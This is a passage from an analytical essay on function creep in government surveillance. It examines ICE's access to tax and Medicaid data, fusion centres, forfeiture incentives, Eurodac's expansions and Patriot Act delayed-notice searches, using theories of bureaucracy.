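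The other source was Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The agency that runs it had long refused to share patients' data for immigration enforcement, and ICE had had a policy against using the data since at least 2013, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part the PI* (2025). The Medicaid agency began sharing the data in June 2025, and a formal agreement followed in July. Fortune (2026) reported that the agreement would allow ICE to receive data on nearly 80 million patients. It also described ELITE, a Palantir tool that uses Medicaid data to map people ICE may want to deport and gives a "confidence score" for each person's current address. An agent can therefore consult the health records by looking at a map, which is the last step of the bus-card chain.

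More than 20 states sued. Judge Vince Chhabria blocked the sharing of their residents' data in August 2025, then allowed some of it in December after the agencies issued new policies. Axios' *Trump administration can share certain Medicaid information with ICE, judge rules* (2025) lists the data ICE could receive on people living in the country illegally: citizenship and immigration status, address, phone number, date of birth and Medicaid ID. Chhabria paused the sharing again in late May 2026, after officials admitted sending ICE data on millions of people, including some who were in the country legally. According to Becker's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data* (2026), he ruled on 3 September that ICE may not receive data on people with valid visas, and told the two sides to work out protection for others who are in the country lawfully but temporarily.

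Both sets of records had existed for decades, and for at least twelve years only agency policy kept the Medicaid data out of immigration enforcement. So a change in what the government wanted, rather than how easy the data was to query, determined when the new use began. But because the records already existed, the government could then act within weeks and on millions of people at once. A new collection programme would have needed money, staff and probably a vote in Congress.

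### The argument for sharing

Keeping records apart can also lead to deaths. The CIA tracked Khalid al-Mihdhar to a meeting of al-Qaeda suspects in Malaysia, which Nawaf al-Hazmi also attended. In early 2000 the agency learned that al-Mihdhar held a US visa and that al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. Neither man was on a watchlist until late August 2001. Both had used their real names in the United States, but the FBI was still looking for them when they helped hijack the aircraft that hit the Pentagon.

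In its 2004 report, the 9/11 Commission thought that a search with more resources might have found them. It complained that agencies punished officials for sharing too much and seldom rewarded them for sharing. More generally, it argued that nobody can know in advance which record will matter to which investigator, so a rule that requires proof of need before disclosure will block connections that nobody has thought of yet. On this view, the main reason to keep data is to be able to answer unforeseen questions.

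Detecting fraud is another good reason to pool records. A state that pays food aid cannot tell from its own files whether somebody is also claiming in a neighbouring state. In July 2025 the US Department of Agriculture asked the states for recipients' Social Security numbers, birth dates, addresses and benefit amounts to build a national database, StateScoop reported. The food aid programme serves about 42 million people. Most states complied. The administration says the data show more fraud than people had believed, but it has not released the details, according to an Associated Press report in the Butler Eagle.

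Reuse also saves people from giving the same information twice, and it can be lawful. According to MyAttorneyUSA (2026), Chhabria found that sharing basic Medicaid details was "clearly authorized by law" and that the agencies had adequately explained their decisions. That comes close to what Koops asks of anyone who changes a system's function.

### Consent and accuracy

The reply on consent starts from the fact that people gave Medicaid their addresses to get medical care, and gave them to the IRS because the law required it and promised confidentiality. If they come to expect that sharing an address could lead to arrest, some will stop enrolling or filing. Reusing archived data doesn't use it up, but it can reduce the supply of new data that the agencies need for their declared purpose, a problem port scanners don't have. The head of the Center for Taxpayer Rights, which sued the IRS, said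 that trust in the tax system depends on protecting taxpayers' information. The states in the Medicaid case made a similar point about patients. These are predictions by parties to lawsuits, not counts of people who stayed away, but the mechanism is plausible.

Consent also explains part of the legal trouble over food aid. The court found the department's demand for data probably unlawful, in part because the administration had said it would use the data for purposes unrelated to benefits, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office. A database limited to checking for double claims would have been easier to defend. JURIST's *US federal court blocks SNAP funding cuts over states' refusal* reports that 21 states may therefore refuse without losing federal funds while the case continues; California alone stood to lose up to $338 million a quarter. The government has also sued separately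 for the records of Kentucky, Michigan, Minnesota and Pennsylvania. Mealey's *States, D.C. Can't Enjoin 4 USDA SNAP Data Suits Despite Issue Overlap* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the judge declined to stop those four suits, although they overlap with the states' own case.

An agency keeps its records only as accurate as its own purpose requires. An old address on a tax file may misdirect a letter, but the same address on an arrest list can send armed officers to the wrong family. The IRS estimated that ICE had supplied incomplete or insufficient addresses for less than 5 per cent of the people whose details the IRS released, which could still mean more than 2,000 people. One Medicaid file that supposedly listed refugees in Minnesota also included US citizens.

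Small error rates matter more when a search covers a whole population. Suppose that 1 in 200 of the 42 million food-aid recipients claims twice, and that a matching program catches 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. At these invented rates, the program will flag 189,000 people correctly and about 418,000 wrongly, so more than two-thirds of those it flags will be innocent. These errors are tolerable if a clerk checks each case, but very harmful if the program stops payments by itself.

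Before 9/11, the CIA failed to pass on what it knew about two men it already suspected and could name. A rule that allowed requests about named suspects, with reasons, would have been enough for it to share that information. The Commission's argument is strong against agencies that withhold such information, but it gives much less support to handing over the records of 80 million patients, almost none of whom are suspected of anything.

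### What to check, and how to make searches dearer

An investigator can start with the age of the oldest record. If fare disputes close after 60 days but the bus company holds five years of fare-card taps, it is keeping the older ones for another purpose or for no particular purpose. The investigator should also check whether the records carry an identifier that other databases use, such as a Social Security number, because that makes matching easier. Bulk exports and standing logins are also signs that the data is easy to query, since they give access without a decision about each request.

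If an agency keeps query logs, they show how many searches produce a result. The IRS request, with 27 names submitted for each address found, shows how people search when it takes no effort. The logs may also reveal a safeguard that has stopped working, such as a compulsory field that accepts any entry. Searches of police plate-reader networks can be checked in the same way.

Deletion is the strongest remedy if it happens before anyone shares the data. After that, it is hard to delete every copy and even harder to prove that none remain. *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (Joffe-Block, 2026) describes a file on millions of patients that the Medicaid agency wrongly sent to ICE in January 2026. ICE passed it to Palantir. The Medicaid agency later sent ICE the same file again by mistake. ICE deleted it, searched more widely a day later and found that half a dozen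 users still had copies of the January version. An ICE official then told the court that it was technically difficult to promise that the agency had found every variation of the file. A fixed deletion date at the original agency avoids this problem but destroys records that might have solved a later case.

Charging for each query restores some of the cost that automation removed. In Bankston and Soltani's figures, a month of phone tracking cost $2,800 from T-Mobile, which charged by the day, and $30 from Sprint, which charged by the month. US law limits such fees to the company's reasonable direct costs, so the fees should fall as the work is automated. A charge meant to discourage queries has to stay fixed as those costs fall. At $5 a name, ICE's request to the IRS would have cost $6.4 million, or about $135 for each address obtained, while a detective looking up one murder suspect would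 pay only $5.

However, a rich agency can afford the fees, and they give the holder of the data a reason to welcome more searches. *Search and Seizure Budgets* (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, 2023) suggests capping the number of searches and seizures the police may carry out in a given period, a limit they could not pay to exceed. A cap forces them to choose the cases that matter most, as the cost of a car team used to.

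Yes-or-no answers limit what leaves the archive. A state could ask whether an applicant already receives food aid elsewhere and learn only "yes" or "no", which would catch double claims without giving anyone a national file of addresses. A check on an AI chip could likewise report whether the chip is in a permitted country and withhold its telemetry. The method fails if the questioner can ask unlimited questions of any kind, because *n* yes-or-no answers can distinguish between 2<sup>*n*</sup> possibilities. Twenty answers are enough to pick out one address in a million. The holder therefore has to fix the list of questions and limit how often anyone may ask them. The holder also still has the full records, and a later government can replace the yes-or-no service with a bulk transfer as quickly as the Medicaid agency dropped its old policy in June 2025.

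## Agencies that gain from a wider mission

Cheap equipment and cheap data lower the cost of a new use, but somebody in government still has to want it. Officials may want the result, such as a solved case, or they may want what the extra work would bring their agency. Both count towards *b*, the worth of a use to the people who decide on it, and they are easier to study apart:

*b* = *v* + *g*

Here *v* is the value that officials place on the result, and *g* is what their agency gains in money, staff, independence and standing. An agency may take on work whose results hardly matter if *g* is large, and may refuse work that would do a lot of good if *g* is negative. Three well-known theories of bureaucracy disagree about what officials want, and therefore about *g*.

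### Bigger budgets, more independence or better jobs

The economist William Niskanen argued in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971) that the head of an agency wants the largest possible budget, because pay, staff, reputation and power tend to grow with it. The legislature knows roughly what the agency's work is worth, but only the agency knows what the work costs, and the legislature has no rival supplier to ask. So the agency can offer a single large package that the legislature must accept or reject as a whole.

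Suppose, with invented figures, that a legislature values the year's first search of a police database at $100, and that this value falls by $10 for every thousand searches made. Each search costs $60 in analysts' time. The legislature should fund 4,000 searches, which are worth $320,000 and cost $240,000. A budget-seeking agency would ask for 8,000, which are worth $480,000 and cost the same amount. The last 4,000 lose $80,000, but the total doesn't show this loss because the surplus on the first 4,000 offsets it.

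The excess almost disappears when searches are nearly free. At $5 each, the best number is 9,500, and the agency would stop at 10,000 because the legislature would place no value on another search. Niskanen's theory therefore predicts the most waste in uses that need a lot of staff. When searches are cheap, the agency gains by charging far more than the work costs. In later writing, Niskanen gave more weight to this spare money than to the size of the budget.

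The political scientist James Q. Wilson thought that agencies care more about autonomy than money. In *Bureaucracy* (1989), he describes officials who want a task their staff understand, few rivals and loyal supporters, and who will turn down funding to keep them. J. Edgar Hoover kept the FBI out of drug enforcement for decades, partly because he feared that drug money would corrupt its agents. Agencies also avoid work that has hurt them before. After congressional inquiries in the 1970s exposed the FBI's campaigns against political groups, the bureau sharply cut back its domestic-security investigations.

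Patrick Dunleavy, another political scientist, pointed out that senior officials gain little from most of the money in their budgets, since much of it goes straight to contractors, other agencies or the public. They would rather run a small, elite office close to ministers, do interesting work and leave routine tasks to others. Dunleavy called this bureau-shaping.

| Theory | New uses an agency should welcome | New uses it should resist | What would count against the theory |
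|---|---|---|---|
| Niskanen: budget | Any that bring money, especially staff-heavy work | Requests that come without funding | The agency turns down funded work |
| Wilson: autonomy | Work close to its main task that no rival does | Work that brings scandal, rivals or shared control | The agency accepts money that puts it under another agency's control |
| Dunleavy: bureau-shaping | Analysis and advice for senior politicians | Bulk checks and routine enforcement, unless a contractor does them | Senior officials fight to keep large routine operations |

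### Push and pull

A monitoring system can spread through push, when its holder offers it for new work, or through pull, when another agency asks for access. Immigration officials' request to the tax service for addresses was an example of pull. The Newzbin case was another, in which the pull came from film studios and BT resisted.

The paperwork usually differs depending on whether the agency that holds the monitoring system pushed for the new use or another agency asked for it. A holder that pushes will have given demonstrations, offered training, circulated success stories and requested money for the new use in its own budget. When another agency asks, the records include letters citing that agency's mission, legal opinions by its lawyers, and sometimes complaints from the holder about the workload. The first formal request is weak evidence by itself, because a holder that wants a new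 user can invite an agency to send one. Emails and meeting notes from the preceding months are more reliable.

Sometimes a president, minister or funding body orders the change, and neither agency's interest explains it. Each route needs a different remedy. Changing how an agency earns its budget can weaken push, and restricting access can block pull, but only a law that binds the president, minister or funding body can stop an order from above.

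### How fusion centres moved from terrorism to all crimes

A fusion centre is an office where American state, local and federal officials pool and analyse information. States and cities began to set them up in 2003, with federal grants, to share intelligence about terrorism, but the centres soon widened their work to cover any crime or hazard. There are now 80, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute critical of them.

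The Congressional Research Service's *Fusion Centers*, written about six years after the September 2001 attacks and based on interviews with the centres, gives the best account of how fusion centres widened their missions. Many of the earliest centres dealt only with terrorism, but by the time of the interviews fewer than 15 per cent of centres described their mission that way. A little more than 40 per cent said they covered all crimes, and about as many said they covered all hazards as well as all crimes, which could include hurricanes. These figures include later centres that had a broad mission from the start, but many counterterrorism centres had widened theirs within the previous year, some without changing any official documents.

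The officials gave three reasons. Some believed the whole country was moving towards a broader model and that they had to follow. Others said local police would not cooperate with a centre that worked only on terrorism, because they worried far more about gangs, drugs and street crime. One centre said a wider purpose let it apply for more kinds of grant.

Only that last reason directly fits Niskanen's theory, and just one centre gave it, although officials may be reluctant to volunteer it. The need to win over local police fits Wilson's theory better, since an agency without supporters doesn't stay independent for long. It also looks like pull, because the centres were adapting to what their users wanted. Quarrels over territory also support Wilson's theory. Centre staff complained that federal agencies kept promoting "pet projects", and that there were so many competing information systems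 that reading them all could fill every working day. In a few places the local FBI leadership stopped offering to arrange security clearances for centre staff, so the centres turned to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) instead.

Some agencies wanted a wider mission before the fusion centres existed. Before the attacks, one state had discussed building a centre modelled on the federal government's regional anti-drug centres, but lacked the political support to fund it. After the attacks, officials revised the proposal, and it became the state's fusion centre. More commonly, a state police force enlarged its existing intelligence unit, and the resulting centres were nicknamed "state police intelligence on steroids". These centres got their funding because of the threat of terrorism, but their staff already had other crimes to investigate.

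Most centres had no founding law of their own and relied on the general powers of the state police, internal memos and agreements between agencies. A police chief could therefore widen the mission without asking a legislature, so *p*, the political and legal difficulty of expanding, was low. Without a founding law, it is also hard to establish what a centre's original mission was. David Carter, the assistant police chief who oversaw the Austin centre, said in 2012 that it had covered all crimes from the beginning. Its burglary and drug work was therefore consistent with Austin's own plans, though it went beyond the purpose for which Congress provided funding.

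### What the Senate found in 2012

The Los Angeles Times' *Anti-terror data centers criticized* (2012) describes a 146-page report from a two-year inquiry by the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The investigators read all 610 draft intelligence reports that the anti-terror centres had sent to DHS between April 2009 and April 2010. DHS reviewers had cancelled 188 of them, nearly a third, often because they contained nothing useful or might have broken rules that protect civil liberties. DHS published 386 unclassified reports from the same period, and the investigators found any link to terrorism in only 94, about 24 per cent. Most of the rest concerned ordinary crime, largely the smuggling of drugs, cash or people.

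Some drafts had little to do with crime. Security Magazine mentions one about a Muslim community group's list of recommended books, and others about US citizens who had spoken at mosques. DHS also could not say what the centres had cost. Its estimates of federal spending since 2003 ranged from $289 million to $1.4 billion, and states and cities had contributed money too.

DHS called the Senate report outdated and inaccurate, and objected that the investigators had focused on what the centres sent to Washington and ignored how local governments benefited from working with federal intelligence officials. Dansky (2012), writing for the American Civil Liberties Union, notes that the subcommittee's own parent committee denounced the report and credited the centres with a "significant role in many recent terrorism cases". DHS had pointed in particular to a 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway,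 but the FBI was already investigating it when the Colorado centre helped. PolitiFact gave weight to the subcommittee because its inquiry had been long, independent and bipartisan, but thought the objections strong enough to rule out sweeping conclusions.

DHS was right that the sample leaves out most of what the centres did. About 70 centres existed at the time, so 610 drafts in 13 months comes to less than one a month from each, and staff must have spent most of their time on something else. But the reply is a poor defence against the charge of function creep. If the main benefit was help with local policing, the centres had become chiefly a tool for local policing, whether or not that was a good use of the money. The low share of terrorism reports is weaker evidence than it looks, because terrorism is rare and a centre that reported honestly would have little terrorism to report in most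 states.

### The centres in 2025 and 2026

The centres have always depended on unreliable federal support. GAO, Congress's audit office, found early on that uncertainty over federal money and staff made it hard for centre officials to plan, and that DHS had responded by loosening restrictions on their grant spending. When DHS planned in 2025 to shrink its intelligence office, which works with the centres, by nearly 75 per cent, the centres' users objected. According to Nextgov's *Trump admin faces multi-front pushback on reported plans* (2025), the National Fusion Center Association signed a joint protest with groups representing big-city police chiefs, county sheriffs and state investigators.

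In a separate letter to Congress, quoted by CBS News, the National Sheriffs' Association defended the office for its part in detecting organised crime, threats to election security and domestic extremism. The letter shows how a wide mission protects a budget. Each added purpose gives another group a reason to defend the office, and gives the office other work to cite in years without a terrorist attack. The letter is not evidence of how centres spend their time, because lobbyists choose the arguments they expect to work.

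By February 2026 the association had a new chance to stress the centres' value, at a House hearing on security at major events. Sena (2026) spoke there for all 80 centres in *Statement for the Record*. That summer The Intercept (2026) described the bulletins the centres were sending out. Many covered matters such as devices that copy bank cards at cash machines, and others covered foreign terrorism, including a new issue of an al-Qaeda magazine. A 28-page report from Florida on antifa, the loose left-wing movement, began by defining it as terrorism.

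That last subject came more from Washington than from any centre's search for work. Patel (2026), in *Co-opting Local Police to Suppress Dissent*, argues that a presidential order has turned the police cooperation built up after 2001 against the administration's political opponents. Washington can also apply pressure through funding. CBS News' *25 states sue FEMA and DHS, accusing Trump administration of withholding funding* reports the states' allegation that the government is holding back hundreds of millions of dollars in disaster and security grants to make them change their policies on elections and immigration. Teale (2026), in *Counties and cities sue over counterterrorism grant rule changes*, reports that four local governments brought a similar case in August over election-security conditions on counterterrorism grants.

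Niskanen's theory does not explain those lawsuits well. An official who wanted only a larger budget would accept the conditions to get the money. As Wilson's theory would predict, these governments sued to get the money without the conditions, arguing that states run elections. But elected leaders brought the cases, and a police chief deciding alone might have accepted the conditions.

### What happens when police keep the proceeds

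Economists have used asset forfeiture to test how strongly money alone affects an agency. It is a cleaner test than fusion centres, where too much else changed at the same time. Asset forfeiture is the power of American police to seize cash, cars and other property they link to crime, often without convicting the owner. State laws differ in how much of the proceeds the police may keep. After a 1984 federal law gave local forces a share in federal forfeitures, the yearly total rose from $27 million to $556 million by 1993.

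*Finders keepers* (Baicker and Jacobson, 2007) used records from officials in states such as California, Florida and New York to compare the legal rules on seized money with what police actually gained. When police seized more, counties gave them less from the ordinary budget, taking back what NBER's *Forfeiture Laws, Policing Incentives, and Local Budgets* calls "a significant fraction" of the money. For instance, if the law lets police keep 80 cents of each dollar they seize and the county then cuts their budget by 50 cents, the police gain only 30 cents. Police responded to the gain left after these cuts, seizing more where they could in practice keep what they seized.

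In *To Serve and Collect*, Makowsky, Stratmann and Tabarrok (2019) studied how arrests across the country changed when local governments ran deficits. Because a deficit might change policing anywhere, they isolated the effect of forfeiture money by comparing places where officials could easily keep it with places where they could not. Where officials could keep the money, deficits brought more arrests of Black and Hispanic people for drugs, drink-driving and prostitution, and more seizures of property. Arrests of white people for prostitution rose by a comparable amount, but their arrests for drugs and drink-driving did not respond to deficits. States that let police keep the money may differ in other ways too, but a general rise in drug use during hard times would not easily produce that racial pattern.

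The sums vary widely from place to place. In counties in the middle fifth of the range, fines and forfeitures equalled 7.4 per cent of spending on police and courts in 2012, according to Makowsky and Graham (2021). In the top 5 per cent of counties, they covered about half. These figures leave out proceeds from selling confiscated property, so they understate what some police forces collect.

These results carry over best to monitoring systems that bring in money, such as speed cameras or software that recovers overpaid benefits. Most monitoring agencies can't keep money from what they find. Their reward is a better case for next year's budget, which comes later and depends on persuading somebody, so it probably has a weaker effect. The studies are good evidence that rewards change how hard an agency works at a task and whom it pursues. But the police in these studies made more use of powers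 they already had, while an agency that takes on a new task usually also needs new permission.

### Signs to look for

An investigator should first find out whether an agency's funding rises with the number of cases, searches or reports, and then, following Baicker and Jacobson, whether the parent government takes the gain back the next year. A written formula that rewards volume may have little effect if the government does so, while an informal habit of praising the busiest office may have a large effect. Knowing what happens to staff who produce a lot of worthless work also helps. The Senate investigators found that officials who repeatedly wrote useless fusion-centre reports faced no real consequences.

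A fading threat is another sign, because an agency that is losing its original task must find another or shrink. The American charity now called the March of Dimes was founded to fight polio, and turned to birth defects in 1958, after a vaccine had greatly reduced the disease. One can check for this by plotting the yearly number of cases that fall under the system's declared purpose beside its budget. If cases fall and the budget doesn't, the system has probably taken on new purposes or soon will. But a low count is ambiguous, because a port that finds no smuggled weapons may not need its scanners, or smugglers may have learned to avoid them.

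A user list that includes phrases such as "partner agencies" or "other authorised users" lets the holder add users on its own, which makes both push and pull easy. Fusion centres admitted firefighters, public-health officials and selected companies in this way, and each had its own idea of what the centre was for.

### Closed user lists and separate holders

A closed user list names every agency that may use a system, in a law or contract that the holder cannot change alone. Any other agency that wants access must then publicly ask for an amendment, which raises *p*. The list doesn't stop agencies already on it from using the system for new purposes, so it should also state each agency's permitted purposes.

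An agency left off such a list can also get information by asking a listed agency to search for it. The Congressional Research Service found that fusion centres in the same building as an FBI team often had indirect access to FBI systems, because a federal official would look things up for state and local colleagues. To prevent this, the rules have to cover searches on behalf of others, and the system has to record who asked for each search as well as who ran it.

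A separate holder is a body that keeps the data but does none of the enforcement, and so gains nothing from a new use. Formal separation is not enough. The tax service and the Medicaid agency both supplied data to the immigration agency, which was separate from them but answered to the same president. Private companies have sometimes resisted sharing data more successfully. Fusion centres got little data from businesses, which worried about weak safeguards, industrial espionage and their customers' privacy. Even police forces do not automatically share their files with one another, and one of the more mature centres could access only 30 per cent of the law-enforcement data in its own state.

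A separate holder therefore needs the means to refuse: a budget that doesn't depend on the number of searches, a head who can't be fired by whoever oversees the enforcement agencies, and the right to contest a demand in court. But this protection slows urgent requests and requires the holder to have its own staff and money, which may give it ambitions of its own.

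## Adjacent threats that invite a wider scope

An agency that wants a wider mission needs a reason it can give in public. The easiest reason to find is a threat similar to the one its monitoring system already covers. Such a threat can raise *b*, and the similarity lowers *p* because the public has already accepted something like it.

### Purpose by analogy

Suppose the port that scans for smuggled weapons keeps its images, and a synthetic opioid starts killing people in the city. The drug squad asks to search the images for the opioid. It argues that the port looks for guns because guns kill people, that the opioid kills more, and that the images already exist. A politician who refuses will have to explain why preventing shootings justifies a search but preventing overdoses doesn't. In this pattern, called purpose by analogy, a power is extended to a new threat because the threat resembles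 the old one, the tool already exists, and refusing seems inconsistent.

The argument works only if deaths were the whole reason for granting the power. Legislators may also have relied on the rarity of the threat, which meant few innocent people would be searched, or on the failure of ordinary methods against it. If police dogs already find most of the opioid, a politician can refuse the request without being inconsistent. It helps to list the features of the original threat that justified the power and check which ones the new threat shares. Sometimes it shares them all, in which case the extension is sound and delay may lead to deaths.

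Reasonable steps can add up to a large change. Suppose officials will extend a power to any offence at least 80 per cent as serious as the last one they accepted. After six extensions, the power can reach offences only 26 per cent as serious as the original (0.8<sup>6</sup> = 0.26). Officials can prevent this by comparing each proposal with the original purpose instead of the latest extension.

The new threat may also only slightly resemble the original one. Piracy had little in common with child abuse, but the same filter could block both, and that was enough for the film studios' case against BT.

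### Higgs's ratchet and Innes's control creep

The economic historian Robert Higgs gave the best-known account of powers that outlast an emergency in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). In a war or depression, the public wants the government to act, and the government takes on new powers. Afterwards it gives up only some of them, so it enters the next crisis with more power than it had before the last one. Higgs thought this happened partly because people who had lived under the new powers came to see them as normal. The government can also use the remaining powers in a different kind of emergency. Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 to control wartime dealings with enemies, and President Franklin Roosevelt relied on it in 1933, in peacetime, to close the country's banks.

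A power that is larger after a crisis than before doesn't prove a ratchet, because it may have been growing already. Suppose the police ran 100 secret searches a year before a crisis, and the number was rising by 5 a year. The crisis pushes it to 300, and ten years after the crisis began it has fallen back to 180. The old trend would have produced 150 anyway, so the crisis accounts for at most 30. Higgs's account is wrong for this power if the number returns to the trend, or if something else, such as cheaper data, explains the extra searches.

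A few weeks after the September 2001 attacks, the sociologist Martin Innes described a more gradual process in *Control Creep* (2001). It starts with "signal crimes", the few shocking and heavily reported crimes that persuade people something must be done. The government responds with a limited measure. When another problem appears, pressure builds to stretch the measure to cover it. Innes also writes that "failure legitimates expansion", meaning that if the authorities struggle, they ask for more powers.

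Innes's main example is a camera system that the government installed around the City of London because of IRA bombings. It read number plates and checked them against intelligence databases. The authorities later used it routinely to find drivers who hadn't paid their car tax, and its developers offered the technology to councils that wanted to charge motorists for entering city centres. Innes suspects that governments may encourage such everyday uses deliberately, because a tool that only guards against rare attacks is harder to justify to the public than one that also catches ordinary offenders.

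To show that control creep is a real cause, Innes would need evidence that the first measure made the later ones more likely, for example from a comparison of cities that installed such cameras with cities that didn't. The essay gives examples only of measures that spread. Its argument also risks explaining any expansion, whether the original tool worked and attracted new users or failed and was given more powers. A testable version would predict that extensions follow newly noticed problems and that their supporters cite the existing measure as a reason. More than a decade later, *Creep and normalisation* (2014) still called criminological research on how extraordinary powers spread "underdeveloped".

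### Eurodac, from asylum claims to migration control

The EU's fingerprint database, Eurodac, is a good test of both ideas because the EU has rewritten the law governing it twice, and each version states its purposes and reasons. Under the EU's Dublin rules, one member state is responsible for examining each asylum claim. Eurodac began operating in January 2003 to let officials check whether an applicant had already claimed asylum in another country or been caught crossing the EU's border. The founding regulation, passed in 2000, contained safeguards against using the data for anything else.

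The European Commission raised the idea of police access in 2005, in cases of "substantiated suspicion" that a terrorist or other serious criminal had applied for asylum. EMN Belgium (2013) records that the Commission formally proposed access in September 2009, but that the plan lapsed when the Lisbon Treaty came into force. The Commission left police access out of its 2010 proposal and put it back in 2012. It explained, in a text reproduced by EU Monitor, that the police faced a "structural information and verification gap". It also treated police access as part of the bargain over the EU's other asylum laws.

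The EU's privacy watchdog, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), objected. In the EDPS's *EURODAC* (2012), EDPS head Peter Hustinx rejected the idea that data could be used for another purpose "just because the data has already been collected". The police already had ways to consult fingerprints held in other member states, and the Commission had offered no evidence that these were inadequate. Police access would also single out asylum seekers, a vulnerable group. A fingerprint at a crime scene could lead the police to an asylum seeker, but not to most other people, because no similar database covered them.

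Legislators approved police access to Eurodac in 2013, with conditions. The police first had to search their national databases and those of other member states, and could turn to Eurodac only if these failed to identify the person. A separate authority had to check each request, and mass comparisons were forbidden. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 603/2013* (2013) calls police access "a change of the original purpose". Legislators debated the change for years and described it openly, so it hardly fits Koops's definition of function creep. But Eurodac keeps asylum applicants' fingerprints for ten years, so the change also affected people who had applied under the earlier promise.

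The next, much larger expansion began in 2015, when a record 1.9 million sets of fingerprints went into Eurodac and EU governments backed a study of how the system could help them deport people. This eventually led to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1358* (2024).

| | 2013 regulation | 2024 regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | Dublin asylum rules; police searches for terrorism and other serious crime | Ten, including control of irregular immigration, child protection and statistics |
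| Data | Fingerprints and a few details | Also facial images, names and copies of identity documents |
| Minimum age | 14 | 6 |
| People caught crossing the border irregularly | Kept for 18 months | Kept for 5 years |
| People found staying illegally | Compared but not stored | Stored for 5 years |
| Sharing with countries outside the EU | Prohibited | Allowed in individual cases, to help return people |

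According to the regulation, governments struggle to identify undocumented people they want to return, and need to detect those who move from one member state to another. One stated reason for the lower age limit is to help trace missing children and reunite families. Jacob (2025), in *Managing migration through data*, expects the new system to help with returns, but doubts that young children's fingerprints and faces will match reliably as they grow. Jacob also points out that the system will not record signs of vulnerability or the results of age assessments, which is surprising if protecting children was an important aim.

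The 2024 regulation also loosens the rules on police access. A match in another database no longer prevents the police from searching Eurodac, and they may search by name or document as well as by fingerprint. The 2013 text called police access a change to the original purpose, but the new text calls it "a further development to the original purpose", so the first expansion is now treated as an accepted basis for the second.

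Higgs's ratchet fits this history only in part. The Commission proposed an even wider version in 2020, although traffic fell to about 645,000 sets of fingerprints that year. That looks like a crisis measure continuing after the crisis had ended. But arrivals then rose again, and traffic had reached nearly 1.8 million sets by the time legislators agreed on the text in December 2023. Police access had also been under discussion since 2005, long before the crisis. Innes's account fits better, because each extension applied an existing database to a newly pressing problem.

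### What has happened in practice

Police access has led to surprisingly little use. According to eu-LISA's *Eurodac Annual Statistics 2025*, published by the agency that runs the database, national police forces and Europol, the EU's police agency, made the following numbers of searches:

| Year | National police | Europol | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 (from July) | 95 | 0 | 95 |
| 2017 | 550 | 114 | 664 |
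| 2019 | 449 | 0 | 449 |
| 2021 | 446 | 20 | 466 |
| 2023 | 1,592 | 517 | 2,109 |
| 2025 | 362 | 741 | 1,103 |

The 2025 total was about one search for every thousand sets of fingerprints sent to the system, and only nine countries' police forces made any searches that year. The conditions set in 2013 probably kept the numbers down by making each search slow and hard to justify. Perhaps the police also had little need for the data. The new regulation relaxes some of the conditions, so the next few years should help to separate these explanations. If searches rise sharply while crime and asylum applications stay level, the old conditions were the main reason for the low numbers.

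The new Eurodac system started on 12 June 2026, and eu-LISA connected it to a search portal and an identity repository that it can share with other EU databases. People with temporary protection will be added later. Refworld's *2024/1358 Eurodac Regulation* (2024) notes that the article covering them applies only from June 2029. The regulation exempts people who fled the war in Ukraine under the current scheme. Oversight has also grown, and UODO's *The new Eurodac is coming into force* (2026), from Poland's data protection authority, explains that every member state must now have an independent inspection of police use each year, including a sample of the requests. The authority had asked for stronger rights and supervision in Poland's Eurodac law, and legislators accepted some of its demands.

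Registration has been patchy. *Geas* (2026), a German news report from August, reported that only 1.5 per cent of migrants arriving at Germany's border had previously been registered. A September report, *Bundespolizei* (2026), found that many people applying for asylum in Germany had still not been registered elsewhere, despite the new duty.

A fuller database may not help much with the original purpose either. In 2025, the last full year under the old rules, Eurodac matched more than 210,000 asylum applications to an earlier application in another country. Euractiv's *Eurodac-Daten stellen die EU-Migrationsvorschriften auf die Probe* reports that governments made 111,708 requests to transfer applicants that year and carried out 16,620 transfers. Most of the failures came after the database had found a match, because governments had little incentive to complete the transfers. The EU also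 changed the rules on responsibility, but Innes would expect its decision to enlarge a database that was already finding far more matches than governments acted on.

### Secret searches under the Patriot Act

American agents who search a home or office with a warrant normally have to tell the owner promptly. A delayed-notice warrant lets them search in secret and tell the owner later. Congress put these warrants into statute in October 2001 through Section 213 of the Patriot Act, which it passed in response to the September 11 attacks. *The Rapid Rise of Delayed Notice Searches* (2014) calls the section one of the law's "lesser-noticed provisions".

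Investigators have used the power mostly in drug cases. They made 11,129 requests in 2013, according to federal court figures reported by Common Dreams (2014). Drug cases accounted for 9,401 of these (84 per cent) and terrorism cases for 51 (less than 0.5 per cent). The privacy campaigner Mark Jaycox wrote that opponents had predicted this in 2001.

The total had nearly tripled in three years. Common Dreams contrasts it with 47 searches between September 2001 and April 2003, but the two figures measure different things. U.S. Courts' *Delayed-Notice Search Warrant Report* traces the yearly count to the law that renewed the Patriot Act. That count includes requests to extend an earlier delay, so one search can appear more than once. The 2013 shares are old. U.S. Courts' *Delayed Notice Search Warrant* lists a breakdown by offence for every year from 2017 to 2024, and claims about the present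 share should use the table for the year to September 2024.

In fairness, Section 213 never limited secret searches to terrorism. It covers searches for evidence of any federal crime, provided that a judge accepts the reasons for delaying notice. Judges had also allowed secret searches in drug cases before 2001, so the practice did not spread there from terrorism cases. In *United States v. Villegas* (1990), for example, a federal appeals court upheld one at a suspected cocaine factory. Civil rights groups that opposed Section 213 likewise argued that the FBI already had the power.

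As with the fusion centres' reports, the low share for terrorism partly reflects how rare terrorism is. Suppose investigators request a secret search in half of 100 terrorism cases and a tenth of 90,000 drug cases. They will make 50 requests for terrorism and 9,000 for drugs, even though they are five times as likely to request one in a terrorism case.

So the use of the power stayed within the law's text but went far beyond the public case for it, which was about terrorism. Both baselines are legitimate, since the text shows what judges will allow and the public case shows what voters thought they were getting. The two differed from the day the law passed, because legislators had passed a general power during an emergency about one particular threat. The power could therefore be used beyond terrorism without any gradual drift.

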